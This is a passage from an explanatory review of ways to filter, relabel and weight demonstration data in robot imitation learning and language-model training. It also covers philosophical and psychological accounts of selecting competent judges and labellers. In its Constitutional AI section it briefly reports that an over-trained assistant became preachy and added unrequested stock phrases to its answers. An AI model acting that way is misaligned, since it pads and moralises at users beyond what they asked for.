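SmolVLA's 74% gain was a rise from 61 to 106 successes in 1,200 trials, and it shrank to 23% over three runs. Labelling beat plain cloning in six of the nine runs, tied in one and lost in two.

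Part of the gain from labelling may not come from information about quality. When the labelled models were fine-tuned, every demonstration of the target tasks carried the tag "Quality: 5", so the tag did not separate good demonstrations from bad ones. When Yan and colleagues used the same constant tag with models trained by plain behaviour cloning, X-VLA's success rate rose by 1.75 percentage points, most of the 2.08 points it gained from labelling. X-VLA also did better in all three runs when they left the tag out during testing, so prompting for high quality did not help it.

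The best way to use the scores depended on the model. Filtering, which kept the better half of the data, beat labelling on X-VLA in all four comparable settings. SmolVLA did best with labelling, while π0.5 did about equally well with labelling and weighting, and worse with filtering. On a real robot, labelling raised success from 31.7% to 32.5%, or two more successes in 240 trials.

The researchers also compared two ways of measuring progress. The object-centric reward combines the object's progress towards its goal with the gripper's closeness to the object. The approach-aware reward scores reaching for the object separately from handling it. Three annotators marked the unproductive parts of 50 demonstrations, and their judgements correlated more closely with the object-centric scores (0.61) than with the approach-aware ones (0.53).

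But the approach-aware reward was the more reliable filter, beating random selection of the same amount of data by 1.1 to 5.8 points in all four comparisons. When used to filter short segments, the object-centric reward did 3.2 points better than random selection on SmolVLA but 3.0 points worse on X-VLA. The difference between the correlations could be due to chance, since it comes from only 50 demonstrations. Still, Agia and colleagues also found that selecting demonstrations people would rate highly can lower success if those demonstrations teach a strategy that fails in the tests.

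### Correcting the instruction

*Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (Holk, Takanami and colleagues, August 2026) examines sound demonstrations paired with the wrong instruction, such as a robot picking up a bottle when the instruction is to place it in a box. Measures of movement quality don't detect these mismatches, because the movement is fine.

The method compares each recording with the 30 most similar ones and with the average recording for each task. It does this separately for each camera and for the robot's joint sensors, then combines the results and proposes the instruction that fits best. Because it uses the other recordings' instructions to do this, it relies on most of them being right.

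In one experiment, researchers changed 30% of the instructions in a set of 1,260 real-robot demonstrations, trained policies on different versions of the data and ran each policy 80 times. The policy trained on the uncorrected data succeeded in 73.8% of trials. Removing the demonstrations that a detection method flagged raised this to 78.8%, and relabelling them raised it to 90.0%.

The gain from removal could easily be chance, since the 95% interval for the uncorrected data runs from 63% to 82%. The gain from relabelling is much less likely to be chance. Removal may have hurt the hardest stage, placing the object, where success was 50% with the uncorrected data, 40% after removal and 65% after relabelling, though each of these figures comes from only 20 trials. Holk and colleagues suggest that removal left the policy with fewer examples of how to control the arm.

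Relabelling depends on getting the new instructions right. On a second dataset, their method chose the right replacement for 98% of the errors it found, and the policy's success rate rose from 62.5% to 77.5%. With a rival method, whose replacements were right 67% of the time, the success rate was 60.0%. Each policy was tested in 40 trials. Their method also needs a fixed list of possible instructions.

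In principle, relabelling can turn any bad demonstration into a good one. If the company labels an aggressive trip "drive aggressively", the recording demonstrates that instruction flawlessly. Every driver is similarly flawless by their own standards in Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy account. Relabelling helps only if someone recognises the aggression and nobody later instructs the trained system to drive aggressively.

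### Guessing what the demonstrator meant

Actions are harder to correct automatically, because the recordings don't show what a demonstrator meant to do. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, let the training process choose the corrections. For each recorded action a in situation s, they consider the set C of all actions within a distance Δ of it, any of which the demonstrator might have intended. Their general loss is

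L(π) = −Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ Σ_{a′ ∈ C} R(s, a′) log π(a′ | s)

where R is a weight between 0 and 1 for each possible action. If C contains only the recorded action, setting every R to 1 gives plain cloning, and setting some to 0 gives filtering. Intermediate values give weighting, as in DWBC and ILEED.

Sagheb and Losey's own method, Counter-BC, uses the policy's probabilities as R, rescaled to sum to 1 within each set. The loss is then lowest when the policy confidently picks any one action from each set. Neural networks tend to learn smooth rules more easily than irregular ones, so training should find a simple rule that picks an action from every set. They assume this rule is the policy the demonstrators were trying to convey.

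This can go wrong with the three drivers. If Δ is 10 km/h, the sets are 40–60, 42–62 and 56–76. Only speeds from 56 to 60 are in all three, so a policy that satisfies every set drives at least as fast as a plain clone. The third set doesn't include 50 until Δ reaches 16, and at that point all three sets also include 66.

Simple is a reasonable guide to intended when demonstrators' errors scatter around what they meant to do and Δ roughly matches the size of the errors. These conditions may have held when 20 people steered a robot arm that played air hockey, sometimes missing the puck or hitting it off-centre. Over 50 trials per method, policies trained with Counter-BC hit the puck significantly more often than those trained with plain cloning, ILEED or a method that favours common actions. (ILEED was at a disadvantage, because it didn't know who had supplied each recording.)

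Favouring simple rules doesn't help with consistent mistakes, since "always drive at 60" is as simple as "always drive at 50". Good driving can also be more complicated than the simplest rule that fits, for example when a driver slows down for a child near the kerb. Sagheb and Losey found that too large a Δ makes the policy miss such details and can make it do worse than plain cloning. They recommend starting with a small Δ and increasing it gradually to improve performance. This requires a test of performance, so the method still needs some outside information.

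### What removal loses

A recording of a mistake often also shows how to recover from it. *EgoRecovery* (2026) tested whether robots could continue a task from a failed position. Policies trained on 50 clean robot demonstrations never recovered, even when 300 clean human demonstrations were added. Adding 50 robot recoveries instead raised the recovery rate to 52.5%. As *RaC* (2025) explains, a filter might discard such recordings because moving back to a familiar position does not advance the task and so looks like poor performance, even though it allows the robot to try again.

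Removing demonstrations can still be worth the lost data when the dataset is small. *How to Better Train VLAs* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotics contest in which teams could use only the data they were given. For the final, the winning team had about 100 new demonstrations and removed the longest 5% and the shortest 5%. It judged that the long ones contained too few recoveries to make up for the errors before them. The team then used the removed recordings to check whether further training was making the policy forget what it had learned earlier.

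The runner-up removed nothing and scored 69.1 points overall, compared with the winner's 71.0. The two teams also used different robot models, so their scores don't show whether the filtering helped. A third team used length to find recordings to give more weight. In a parcel-scanning task, the robot had to flip face-down parcels, which took extra time. The team searched the longer half of the recordings for flips, checked the results by hand and gave them double weight. The winner's rule might have removed some of the same recordings.

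Filtering by score can easily remove rare situations that lower the score. Suppose 20 of the company's 1,000 trips took place in snow, and all 20 are among the slowest 100. Dropping the slowest tenth then removes every example of driving in snow. Quality labels don't fully solve this problem, because if every snowy trip is labelled low-quality, the policy has no examples of high-quality driving in snow and must extrapolate from other conditions. The company could avoid this by ranking snowy trips only against one another.

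Minority styles, such as considerate late merging, can disappear in the same way. The policy may then have no example of what to do when traffic prevents it from merging early.

### Scoring parts of a demonstration

Scoring short segments could let researchers remove a mistake and keep the recovery. In *SCIZOR*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) give the example of a failed grasp followed by a successful one. They train a model to estimate how many seconds of normal progress separate two images, then compare that estimate with the time that passed. A two-second segment with an estimated half second of progress scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and higher scores are worse.

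Each moment's final score is the average of its own score and the mean score for the whole recording, because a careless operator affects every part of a recording. Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 15.4% across several benchmarks. Their method also removes near-duplicates, so the scoring may not account for all of the improvement.

*WARP-RM* (Yu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) trains a model of progress on successful demonstrations played faster, slower and backwards. The filter keeps one-second pieces of behaviour that end with faster progress than the average reference demonstration, and gives the fastest more weight. In a test on T-shirt folding, with demonstrations of up to 90 seconds, a policy trained by plain behaviour cloning folded 2 of 20 shirts, while one trained on the filtered and weighted third of the data folded 19. A policy trained on the same pieces with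 equal weights folded 16, but the difference between 16 and 19 could be chance.

A much simpler filter, which kept only demonstrations of up to 60 seconds, did about as well. With it, Yu and colleagues' plain clone folded all 20 shirts. Segment scoring on these shorter demonstrations still raised the rate from 32 to 56 shirts an hour.

They also compared several filters on a larger simulated task, keeping 31.5% of the data each time. The policy trained with their own filter placed 290 bottles an hour, compared with 270 for SCIZOR, 271 for DemInf, which scores whole demonstrations, and 237 for plain cloning on all the data. SCIZOR scores smaller pieces but did no better than DemInf, so scoring smaller pieces does not explain the whole improvement. In AXIS-Bench, filtering by segment matched or beat filtering by whole demonstration in five of six comparisons, but labelling whole demonstrations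 worked better than labelling segments in five of six.

Filtering segments by progress scores can still remove the wrong ones. A driver who waits for a pedestrian makes no progress, so a filter that keeps only fast progress would remove the wait. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their progress scores may undervalue preparation and recovery. Yu and colleagues showed that their scores can identify mistakes, but say this does not establish that their filter keeps useful recoveries.

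*Trajectory2Gym* (2026), which deals with software agents that use tools, keeps a failed action and the resulting error message in the history that the policy sees, but excludes the action from the training loss. The policy can then learn to recover from the failure without learning to repeat it. A driving policy with memory could learn to correct a swerve in the same way, if someone had marked where the swerve ended and the correction began.

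Dividing a demonstration into parts can also make a filter worse. Bedi (2026), in *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help*, split robot demonstrations into four phases: approaching an object, descending to it, lifting it and carrying it to the goal. The defect was again a gripper opening too early, this time always during lifting. Bedi ranked the demonstrations in each phase by the score that had produced the best policy in a preliminary test, then averaged each demonstration's four ranks. The table compares the resulting policies' success rates with those from two simpler filters, averaged over five training runs.

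| Scoring method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole demonstration | 92.0% | 58.0% | 30.7% |
| The same score within every phase | 91.3% | 83.3% | 48.0% |
| A different score for each phase | 86.0% | 78.0% | 22.7% |

Choosing a different score for each phase never gave the best results. According to Bedi, this is because only the lifting phase contained information about the defect, and averaging the four phases gave that information only a quarter of the weight. For example, a defective demonstration that ranks at 0.1 for lifting and 0.8 for each of the other three phases, where 1 is best, averages 0.63. It therefore ranks above a clean demonstration with 0.9 for lifting and 0.5 for each of the others, which averages 0.60.

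The evidence covers only one kind of defect, and results varied widely between runs. On Task 2, success with phase-specific scores ranged from 0% to 100%. In the listed results, a score based on gripper timing was best for lifting in both Task 1 and Task 3, which contradicts Bedi's statement that no phase had the same best score in any two tasks.

Bedi used the phase scores to drop whole demonstrations, so the experiment also doesn't test whether removing only the bad segments helps. Whole demonstrations could also be ranked by their lowest phase score instead of their average. This would put the clean demonstration in the example ahead, at 0.5 against 0.1, but Bedi did not test it.

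## Choosing the people instead of the demonstrations

A filter needs a score for every recording. The driving company could instead choose its drivers before recording anything, for their experience, intelligence or fairness, and then clone whatever they do. If those criteria don't depend on how anyone drives, the circularity argument seems not to apply. Philosophers took the same approach long before imitation learning, when they tried to learn about justice or beauty from good judges of it.

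### Rawls's competent judges

John Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, looked for reasonable principles for settling conflicts between people's interests. The plan was to collect the verdicts of competent moral judges on ordinary cases and then find principles that would yield the same verdicts. This resembles inverse reinforcement learning, but Rawls restricted whose verdicts count. A competent judge has four traits to a sufficient degree:

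- normal intelligence, which need not be exceptional
- the knowledge of the world that an average person has, plus the facts of the case
- reasonableness, which means following evidence, looking for reasons on both sides, being willing to reconsider, and allowing for one's own biases
- sympathetic knowledge of the interests at stake, from experience or imagination, and the will to weigh each one as carefully as if it were one's own

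Rawls insisted on defining these traits without reference to a judge's verdicts. He wanted to argue that a principle is reasonable partly because it matches the verdicts of competent judges. If competent judges were defined as people who apply the principle, their agreement with it would be guaranteed and so would not be evidence for it. Similarly, a company that hired only drivers who never cut in could not cite their driving as evidence that cutting in is wrong. Rawls also excluded any verdict that a judge reached by consciously applying a principle, for the same reason.

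Rawls chose these traits because experience suggests that people need them to find things out in any subject. He contrasted them with the tests that ideologies use, which reserve knowledge of justice for members of a race, class or institution, although membership has no known connection with finding things out. The information about good behaviour therefore comes from the assumption that traits which help people answer checkable questions also help them answer questions that nobody can check. This assumption is much weaker than assuming a reward function, but no recording could confirm it.

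The fourth trait is harder to defend as neutral. Giving every interest the same care as one's own is itself a view about justice, and someone who thinks a driver in a hurry may push ahead would fail the test because of that opinion. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, argues more generally that Rawls's results were more doctrinaire than his method should have allowed. A company might be happy to require this kind of fairness, but it would then be setting part of the standard through its hiring.

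Judging well is also different from acting well. Rawls counted a verdict only if the judge had looked into the facts, stood to gain nothing from the decision and would not suffer for it. A driver deciding whether to merge has about a second and gains time by going. The aggressive driver could be intelligent, well informed and fair when judging other people's merging. Rawls's account is therefore a better argument for having such people mark clips than for copying how they drive. The difference between judging and acting is smaller for people who write model answers to strangers' questions, since they usually have little to gain from what they write.

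### Hume's true judges

David Hume had proposed something similar for art in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). People's tastes differ widely, so Hume took the joint verdict of true judges as the standard. True judges have good sense, delicate taste, practice, wide experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Hume's critics have long called this circular, because good art is what true judges approve of, and true judges seem to be the people who can recognise good art.

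One reply is that some of these qualities can be tested without deciding which art is good. Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a barrel of wine. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. The bystanders laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. The key proves that both men could taste what was there, whether or not the wine was good.

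The company could test its instructors in the same way, by showing them clips, asking how close the car came to a cyclist, and comparing their answers with the car's sensor readings. The test would remove instructors who are often wrong by half a metre, who will miss a lot of inconsiderate passing. But finding the key in the barrel didn't settle how much a taste of leather should count against a wine. Two instructors who both see that the car passed at 80 cm can still disagree about whether that was too close, so the test would keep an instructor who notices inconsiderate passing and doesn't mind it.

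### Rating expertise without an answer key

Psychologists who study experts have the same difficulty. As *Performance-based assessment of expertise* observes, answer keys are seldom available in the fields where experts work, which is why people need experts there. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, proposed a measure that doesn't use one, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index. It assumes that experts respond differently to different cases and similarly to similar ones. To calculate it, a researcher has each person score a set of cases at least twice and takes a ratio:

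CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

For k cases scored n times each, the usual measures are

discrimination = n · Σ (mean score for a case − overall mean)² / (k − 1)

inconsistency = Σ (score − mean score for that case)² / (k(n − 1))

Suppose two instructors, Dina and Erik, each watch three clips twice, some weeks apart, and score them from 0 to 10 for good driving.

| Clip | Dina's scores | Erik's scores |
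|---|---|---|
| Considerate merge | 7 and 9 | 5 and 6 |
| Hesitant merge | 4 and 6 | 2 and 3 |
| Cut-in | 1 and 3 | 8 and 9 |

Dina's averages for the clips are 8, 5 and 2, with an overall mean of 5, so her discrimination is 2 × (9 + 0 + 9)/2 = 18. Each of her six scores is 1 point from the average for its clip, so her inconsistency is 6/3 = 2, and her index is 9. Erik's averages are as far apart as Dina's, so his discrimination is also 18. But each of his scores is only half a point from the average for its clip, so his inconsistency is 6 × 0.25/3 = 0.5, and his index is 36.

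By this measure Erik is four times as expert as Dina, but he thinks the cut-in is the best driving of the three. Subtracting each of a judge's scores from 10 would reverse the ranking but leave the index unchanged. A judge who gave 10 to every white car and 0 to every other car would have an infinite index.

Weiss and Shanteau present the two properties as necessary for expertise and the index as a partial definition, so a low value is more informative than a high one. A low value identifies judges who give the same clip 8 one week and 3 the next. These judges do the least harm to a learning method, because their random errors would largely average out over many clips, while Erik's consistent taste for cut-ins would not. The index has the same weakness if the company applies it to driving instead of scoring. An aggressive driver who judges gaps to the metre would score well by responding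 differently to different gaps and consistently to the same gap.

### How OpenAI chose its labellers in 2022

Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI selected the people whose work trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, which OpenAI used to train its GPT-3 model by imitation, and ranked the model's answers for a later stage of training. The screening test for candidates had four parts:

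1. Candidates flagged sensitive text, and the researchers measured how often they agreed with the researchers' own flags.
2. Candidates ranked several model answers to the same request, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
3. Candidates wrote answers to a few sensitive requests, and the researchers rated each answer from 1 to 7.
4. Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

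The researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement on flags and rankings and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers, but made the final choice subjectively. Three of the four parts measured how well a candidate matched the researchers' judgements, and one of those judged the candidate's demonstrations directly. Rawls ruled out choosing people this way, but OpenAI had a different purpose. It wanted people who could apply a standard that its researchers already partly had in mind, so an agreement test makes sense. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to the labellers' preferences and to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they do not claim that either group is the right source of preferences.

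The people who chose the labellers also brought their own views into the data through the instructions they gave. OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness for the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluations. Changing the instruction might have affected the data more than changing the labellers.

The selected labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, less often than a separate group from the same suppliers who had taken no screening test (77.3%). The reason is unclear, but the fourth part of the test may have favoured a more varied group.

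*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), an earlier OpenAI project, tested more directly whether agreement with researchers is a useful filter. Its labellers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time when comparing two summaries. Excluding the labellers who agreed least did not help. Taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If the labellers had disagreed with the researchers independently of one another, the majority would have reached about 81%, so they probably tended to disagree on the same comparisons. In those cases, the labellers may have made the same mistake, or the researchers' judgement may have been the unusual one.

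### Credentials and tests in 2025 and 2026

Developers now publish much less about how they select annotators. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed the documentation of six families of language models and found that early projects usually screened workers partly by their agreement with the developers' own ratings. Anthropic was an exception in 2022, when it deliberately did not filter workers by agreement, hoping to get more diverse data. For recent models, Chalkidis found almost nothing about who the annotators are or how companies choose them.

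The best-documented recent projects recruit professionals, mostly to build tests for models, and rely heavily on credentials. For *GDPval* (2025), a test of models on professional work, OpenAI required at least four years in the occupation, a strong résumé, a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. The experts had 14 years' experience on average. *Xpertbench* (2026) required three years' experience, an examination in the expert's field and a trial task that a senior annotator reviewed.

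Fortune (2025) describes a case closer to imitation learning, OpenAI's Project Mercury, in which former bankers build financial models as training material. Applicants talk to a chatbot about their résumé for about 20 minutes, take a test on financial statements and then build a financial model. Questions about financial statements can have answers that don't depend on OpenAI's preferences, such as whether the accounts balance, while the modelling test leaves more room for taste.

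Selecting people by their credentials can also pick the wrong ones. *DeepFact* (2026) needed experts to check the facts in research reports written by AI. In pilot audits, faculty members had broad expertise but were often less attuned to fine details, so the project recruited current PhD students with publications in the field. It paid them only if they passed a hidden set of questions with known answers. This check is sensible for questions of fact, but for questions about values it would break Rawls's condition that judges must not suffer for their verdicts.

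*D2VBench* (2026), a test of how models handle everyday value dilemmas, did use an agreement test for values. Annotators needed a master's degree, "no obvious value biases" and at least 85 out of 100 in a written test. They also had to label 50 examples and reach a Cohen's kappa above 0.75 with labels that the project treated as correct. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

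κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two labels are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, so a kappa above 0.75 requires matching at least 44 of the 50 answers. That would be good evidence of competence if the questions were factual, but the correct label for a value dilemma is another person's verdict. The test therefore selects people who share that person's values, and their later agreement cannot confirm those values. Whoever decides which biases are obvious also relies on their own values.

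The closest current practice to Rawls's is at Forum AI, a company that recruits experts to set standards for judging AI systems. According to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), candidates work through cases, some with existing scores and some ambiguous, and the company assesses how thorough and disciplined their reasoning is rather than whether their answers match its own. It also builds panels from people with different professional and intellectual perspectives. This improves on an agreement test, but the selectors still have some influence. They have to decide whether an argument is thorough, and they may find gaps more easily in arguments for conclusions they reject.

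A more modest test, which checks only whether people are careful, can be more independent of their preferences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected preferences between model answers in several countries, removed more than 350 annotators who failed repeated checks, including attention tests and reviews of the reasons they gave for their choices. Copying and pasting the same reason shows carelessness whichever answer the annotator preferred.

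### When qualified people disagree

Rawls required verdicts to be stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places would mostly decide similar cases the same way. If a third of them decide one way, a third the other way and the rest don't know, none of their verdicts counts. He thought it unreasonable to be confident that a verdict is correct when competent people disagree about it.

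Such disagreement is common in tasks where a standard is hardest to write down. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), three experts assessed parts of financial models built by AI and agreed on 89.4% of cases, with a kappa of 0.85. By contrast, in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), pairs of experts rated conversations for skill in resolving conflicts and managing projects, and their kappa was only 0.45 to 0.64, even after several rounds of training to rate consistently.

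Low agreement can mean that some experts made mistakes, the instructions were unclear, or the experts value different things. The workflow in *Thomson* (2026) mainly addresses the first two. Experts label a batch of difficult cases independently, discuss their differences, and refer any deadlock to a neutral expert so that the more persistent arguer doesn't win. Goldfarb and colleagues revise unclear instructions but treat deeper differences as "reasonable pluralism". They refer those cases to a larger group and settle them by majority vote if the group can't agree.

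*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of preferences between model answers, collects three to five opinions on each pair of answers and averages the three that agree most, treating the rest as outliers. Suppose five people score a pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and their scores are −1, −1, −1, 3 and 3. The recorded score is −1, a slight preference for the first answer, while the average of all five would be 0.6, in favour of the second. Dropping the two 3s removes an error if those people were careless, but it removes the most important information if they belonged to a group that the first answer insults.

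Rawls's rule suggests a more cautious filter than a majority vote. If nine instructors split five to four against late merging, a majority vote would remove every driver who merges late from the data. Rawls would treat the question as open, so the company would have no grounds for dropping either style. The clone would then merge early on some trips and late on others, which is fine if both are acceptable. But some situations need a convention, such as which of two cars gives way. If the experts split on one of those, the company would have to choose a convention without their support.

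### Which traits are evidence of good behaviour

Agreement between experts is also weaker evidence if they had to agree with someone to be hired. Suppose a company asks candidates to mark 100 clips as good or bad and requires 75% agreement with its own marks. Twenty clips show late merging, which its managers consider rude. A candidate who thinks late merging is fine, and agrees with the managers on 90% of the other clips, scores 72% and fails. A candidate who shares their view of merging and agrees just as often on the other clips scores about 92%. The test allows many random mistakes but can exclude candidates over this one opinion. The resulting panel may then be unanimous about late merging, but that agreement adds no evidence beyond the managers' own opinion.

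The same test would provide independent evidence if the 20 clips were about who had right of way and the answers came from traffic law. Whether a test is independent of the selectors depends on where its answer key comes from. Attention checks, factual examinations and Hume's kind of perception test all have answers that the selectors cannot change to suit their taste. Checking consistency on repeated clips needs no answer key, but Erik's scores show that consistency proves little. Tests of agreement on disputed cases, ratings of candidates' demonstrations and judgements that someone is unbiased mostly repeat the selectors' views.

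Experience is better evidence of some skills than of others. Goldfarb and colleagues cite work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that expert intuition is reliable when the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Drivers get immediate feedback when they brake too hard but almost none when they pass a cyclist too closely, because a cyclist who gives up cycling as a result never tells them. Twenty years of driving is therefore good evidence that someone brakes smoothly but weak evidence that they pass cyclists considerately.

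Most of the independent tests measure competence, so they are of limited use for screening out people with bad aims. Suppose 70 of 100 applicants are good drivers, 20 are careless and 10 are aggressive, and the company gives them all a hazard-spotting test. If 80% of the good drivers, 30% of the careless and 90% of the aggressive pass, the company hires 56 good drivers, 6 careless and 9 aggressive. Careless drivers fall from 20% of applicants to 8% of hires, but aggressive drivers rise from 10% to 13%.

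To exclude the aggressive drivers, the company needs evidence of fairness, Rawls's fourth trait. An interview provides little, because an aggressive applicant knows what to say. Complaints from cyclists and other drivers would be better evidence, and they wouldn't depend on the managers' opinions. But the people who complain are judging how someone drove, so the company would again be relying on judgments of behaviour.

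## Filtering for good conduct in language-model training

The driving company can interview its drivers, but a language model learns from millions of people its developer will never meet. The first stage of training, pretraining, is behaviour cloning on an enormous collection of text. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next word or part of a word. The demonstrators include liars, bullies and people who are confidently wrong. Few web pages come with a reliable record of who wrote them, so developers can't screen the writers, as OpenAI screened its labellers, or estimate each writer's skill, as REALM does. The standard for good behaviour is also broader than for a robot arm, because a good answer should be honest and decent as well as competent.

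### GPT-3's quality filter

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, describes an early quality filter for web text. The raw material was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. As examples of good writing, the researchers took Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, which consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. They then trained a simple classifier to tell this reference text from unfiltered Common Crawl. Its score s runs from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept each page with probability

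(2 − s)^(−9)

The filter always kept a page with a score of 1. The chance of keeping a page was 42% at a score of 0.9, 2.6% at 0.5, and 0.2% at 0. The researchers kept a few low-scoring pages on purpose so that the data would include some writing unlike the reference text.

The reference text served as a trusted set, and choosing it was the only judgement of quality in the procedure. A page scored well if its words resembled those in encyclopedia articles, books and web pages from popular links, and nobody rated any page for truth or decency.

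### Whose writing passed

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter to find out whose writing it kept. They trained it on 240 million words each of reference text and Common Crawl, and it told the two apart with 91.7% accuracy. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. All the writers were students working in the same genre, and each school's location could be matched with census data.

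Schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas got higher scores. Suppose one school is in a county that is 10% rural, in a neighbourhood where half the adults have degrees. Another of the same size and type is in a county that is 80% rural, where 20% of adults have degrees and homes cost a quarter as much. The fitted model puts the first school's average score higher by

0.70 × 0.069 + 0.30 × 0.059 + 2 × 0.010 = 0.086

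or about 9 points out of 100. The school and area characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between newspapers, so they predict an individual newspaper's score poorly. Subject matter made a larger difference. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food.

Gururangan and colleagues also compared the scores with other measures of quality, because richer schools might simply produce better writing. Examiners' marks for 12,100 English-language test essays hardly correlated with the filter's scores (0.12). The filter's scores depended far more on the essay question, with essays about misleading advertisements scoring about 69 points higher than essays about travelling in a group. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than amateur fan fiction. The comparison most relevant to honesty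 used about 17,600 news articles. The filter's scores did not differ significantly between outlets that fact-checkers rated reliable and those they rated unreliable.

### Educational value as the current measure

Developers have since tried other reference texts. *DataComp-LM* (2024) tested several, including online questions paired with their top-voted answers. Its researchers also deleted the headings "See Also" and "References" from Wikipedia articles, because 90% of articles contain at least one of them and a classifier could have learned to select text by these headings instead of by its content.

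Many current filters select for educational value instead. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) describes the method. A large language model scores a sample of pages from 0 to 5 using written criteria, and a much smaller model learns to predict the scores. The smaller model needs little enough compute to run on the whole crawl. Developers typically keep pages that score at least 3. One such classifier, FineWeb-Edu, is widely used, and *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (October 2026) still uses a version of it.

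These filters are based on the assumption that educational text makes models more capable. That may well be true, but educational value is a poor measure of good conduct. Clear, well-organised instructions for defrauding pensioners could have some educational value, and a kind letter to a friend has little.

The scores also depend on style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, keeping the information the same. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and two other classifiers' averages rose by just over 0.4. With a cutoff of 3, roughly 5–7% of pages passed only after the rewrite, depending on the classifier. Some of the problem comes from the large model that supplied the original scores. When people applied the same criteria to 100 pages, their scores averaged 0.77 lower than the model's, though the researchers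 had picked pages whose scores were especially sensitive to rewriting. Someone can therefore make a false claim more likely to enter the training data by writing it as an encyclopedia entry.

### Principles and a model to apply them

Developers mostly teach good conduct after pretraining. A common approach now is to write principles in ordinary language and have a model apply them. It goes back to Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, who trained an assistant at Anthropic without using any human labels of harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles and proceeded as follows:

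1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a request that someone designed to provoke a harmful answer.
2. The same model criticises its answer under a randomly chosen principle, then rewrites it. It repeats this step several times.
3. A pretrained model learns to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The resulting model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a judge model picks the one that better fits a randomly chosen principle.
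5. These choices train a network that scores answers, and its scores become the reward for reinforcement learning.

Steps 1 to 3 correct demonstrations instead of removing them. Steps 4 and 5 learn a reward from comparisons, much as T-REX does. The judge supplied about 183,000 comparisons for harm, and people supplied about 135,000 for helpfulness.

Crowd workers rated the resulting assistant as less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm, but the instructions to workers had changed since those labels were collected. For this test, the researchers told workers to prefer answers that explained a refusal over evasive ones, whereas the earlier instructions had probably favoured evasion. With too much training, the new assistant also became preachy and added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers.

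Written principles have since become longer and more public. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes a document, used in training, that explains the reasons behind its guidance. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found that developers around the world now publish such documents, with little independent guidance on how to write them.

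OpenAI's new Model Spec directly addresses the problem of inferring people's aims. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns against following instructions only literally and against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. If a user may later regret sending an angry email, the model should point this out and leave the decision to the user. Mowshowitz notes that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with hard cases.

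### Where the judge gets its standard

A list of principles states part of the standard, but someone still has to interpret it. One of Bai and colleagues' principles is to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Like Hume's account of true judges, it lists the person's qualities without saying what that person would decide. The model acting as judge has to infer those decisions from what it learned in training. In most of Bai and colleagues' experiments, this was a pretrained model, so what it had learned about wise and ethical people came largely from the same kind of text that needed filtering.

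A language model can help filter for good conduct without a formal definition because its training data includes people's judgements of conduct as well as examples of bad conduct. Someone who lies online may condemn lying in the next post, and a model trained on both can learn to lie and also learn what most writers count as a lie. This approach assumes that people's written judgements are mostly sincere and sound. Bai and colleagues tested language models as judges on 438 pairs of answers and found that the largest came close to a network trained on several hundred thousand human preferences. But the researchers had decided which answers were correct, so the test measured agreement with them. If most writers share a mistaken view, a judge will probably share it too.

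Different judges also interpret the same principle differently. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had six models apply principles to pairs of answers from three datasets. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 73% of the time. A single model agreed with itself on repeated runs about 81% of the time, and agreement by chance would be 50%. So the models' differing interpretations added to the inconsistency each already had.

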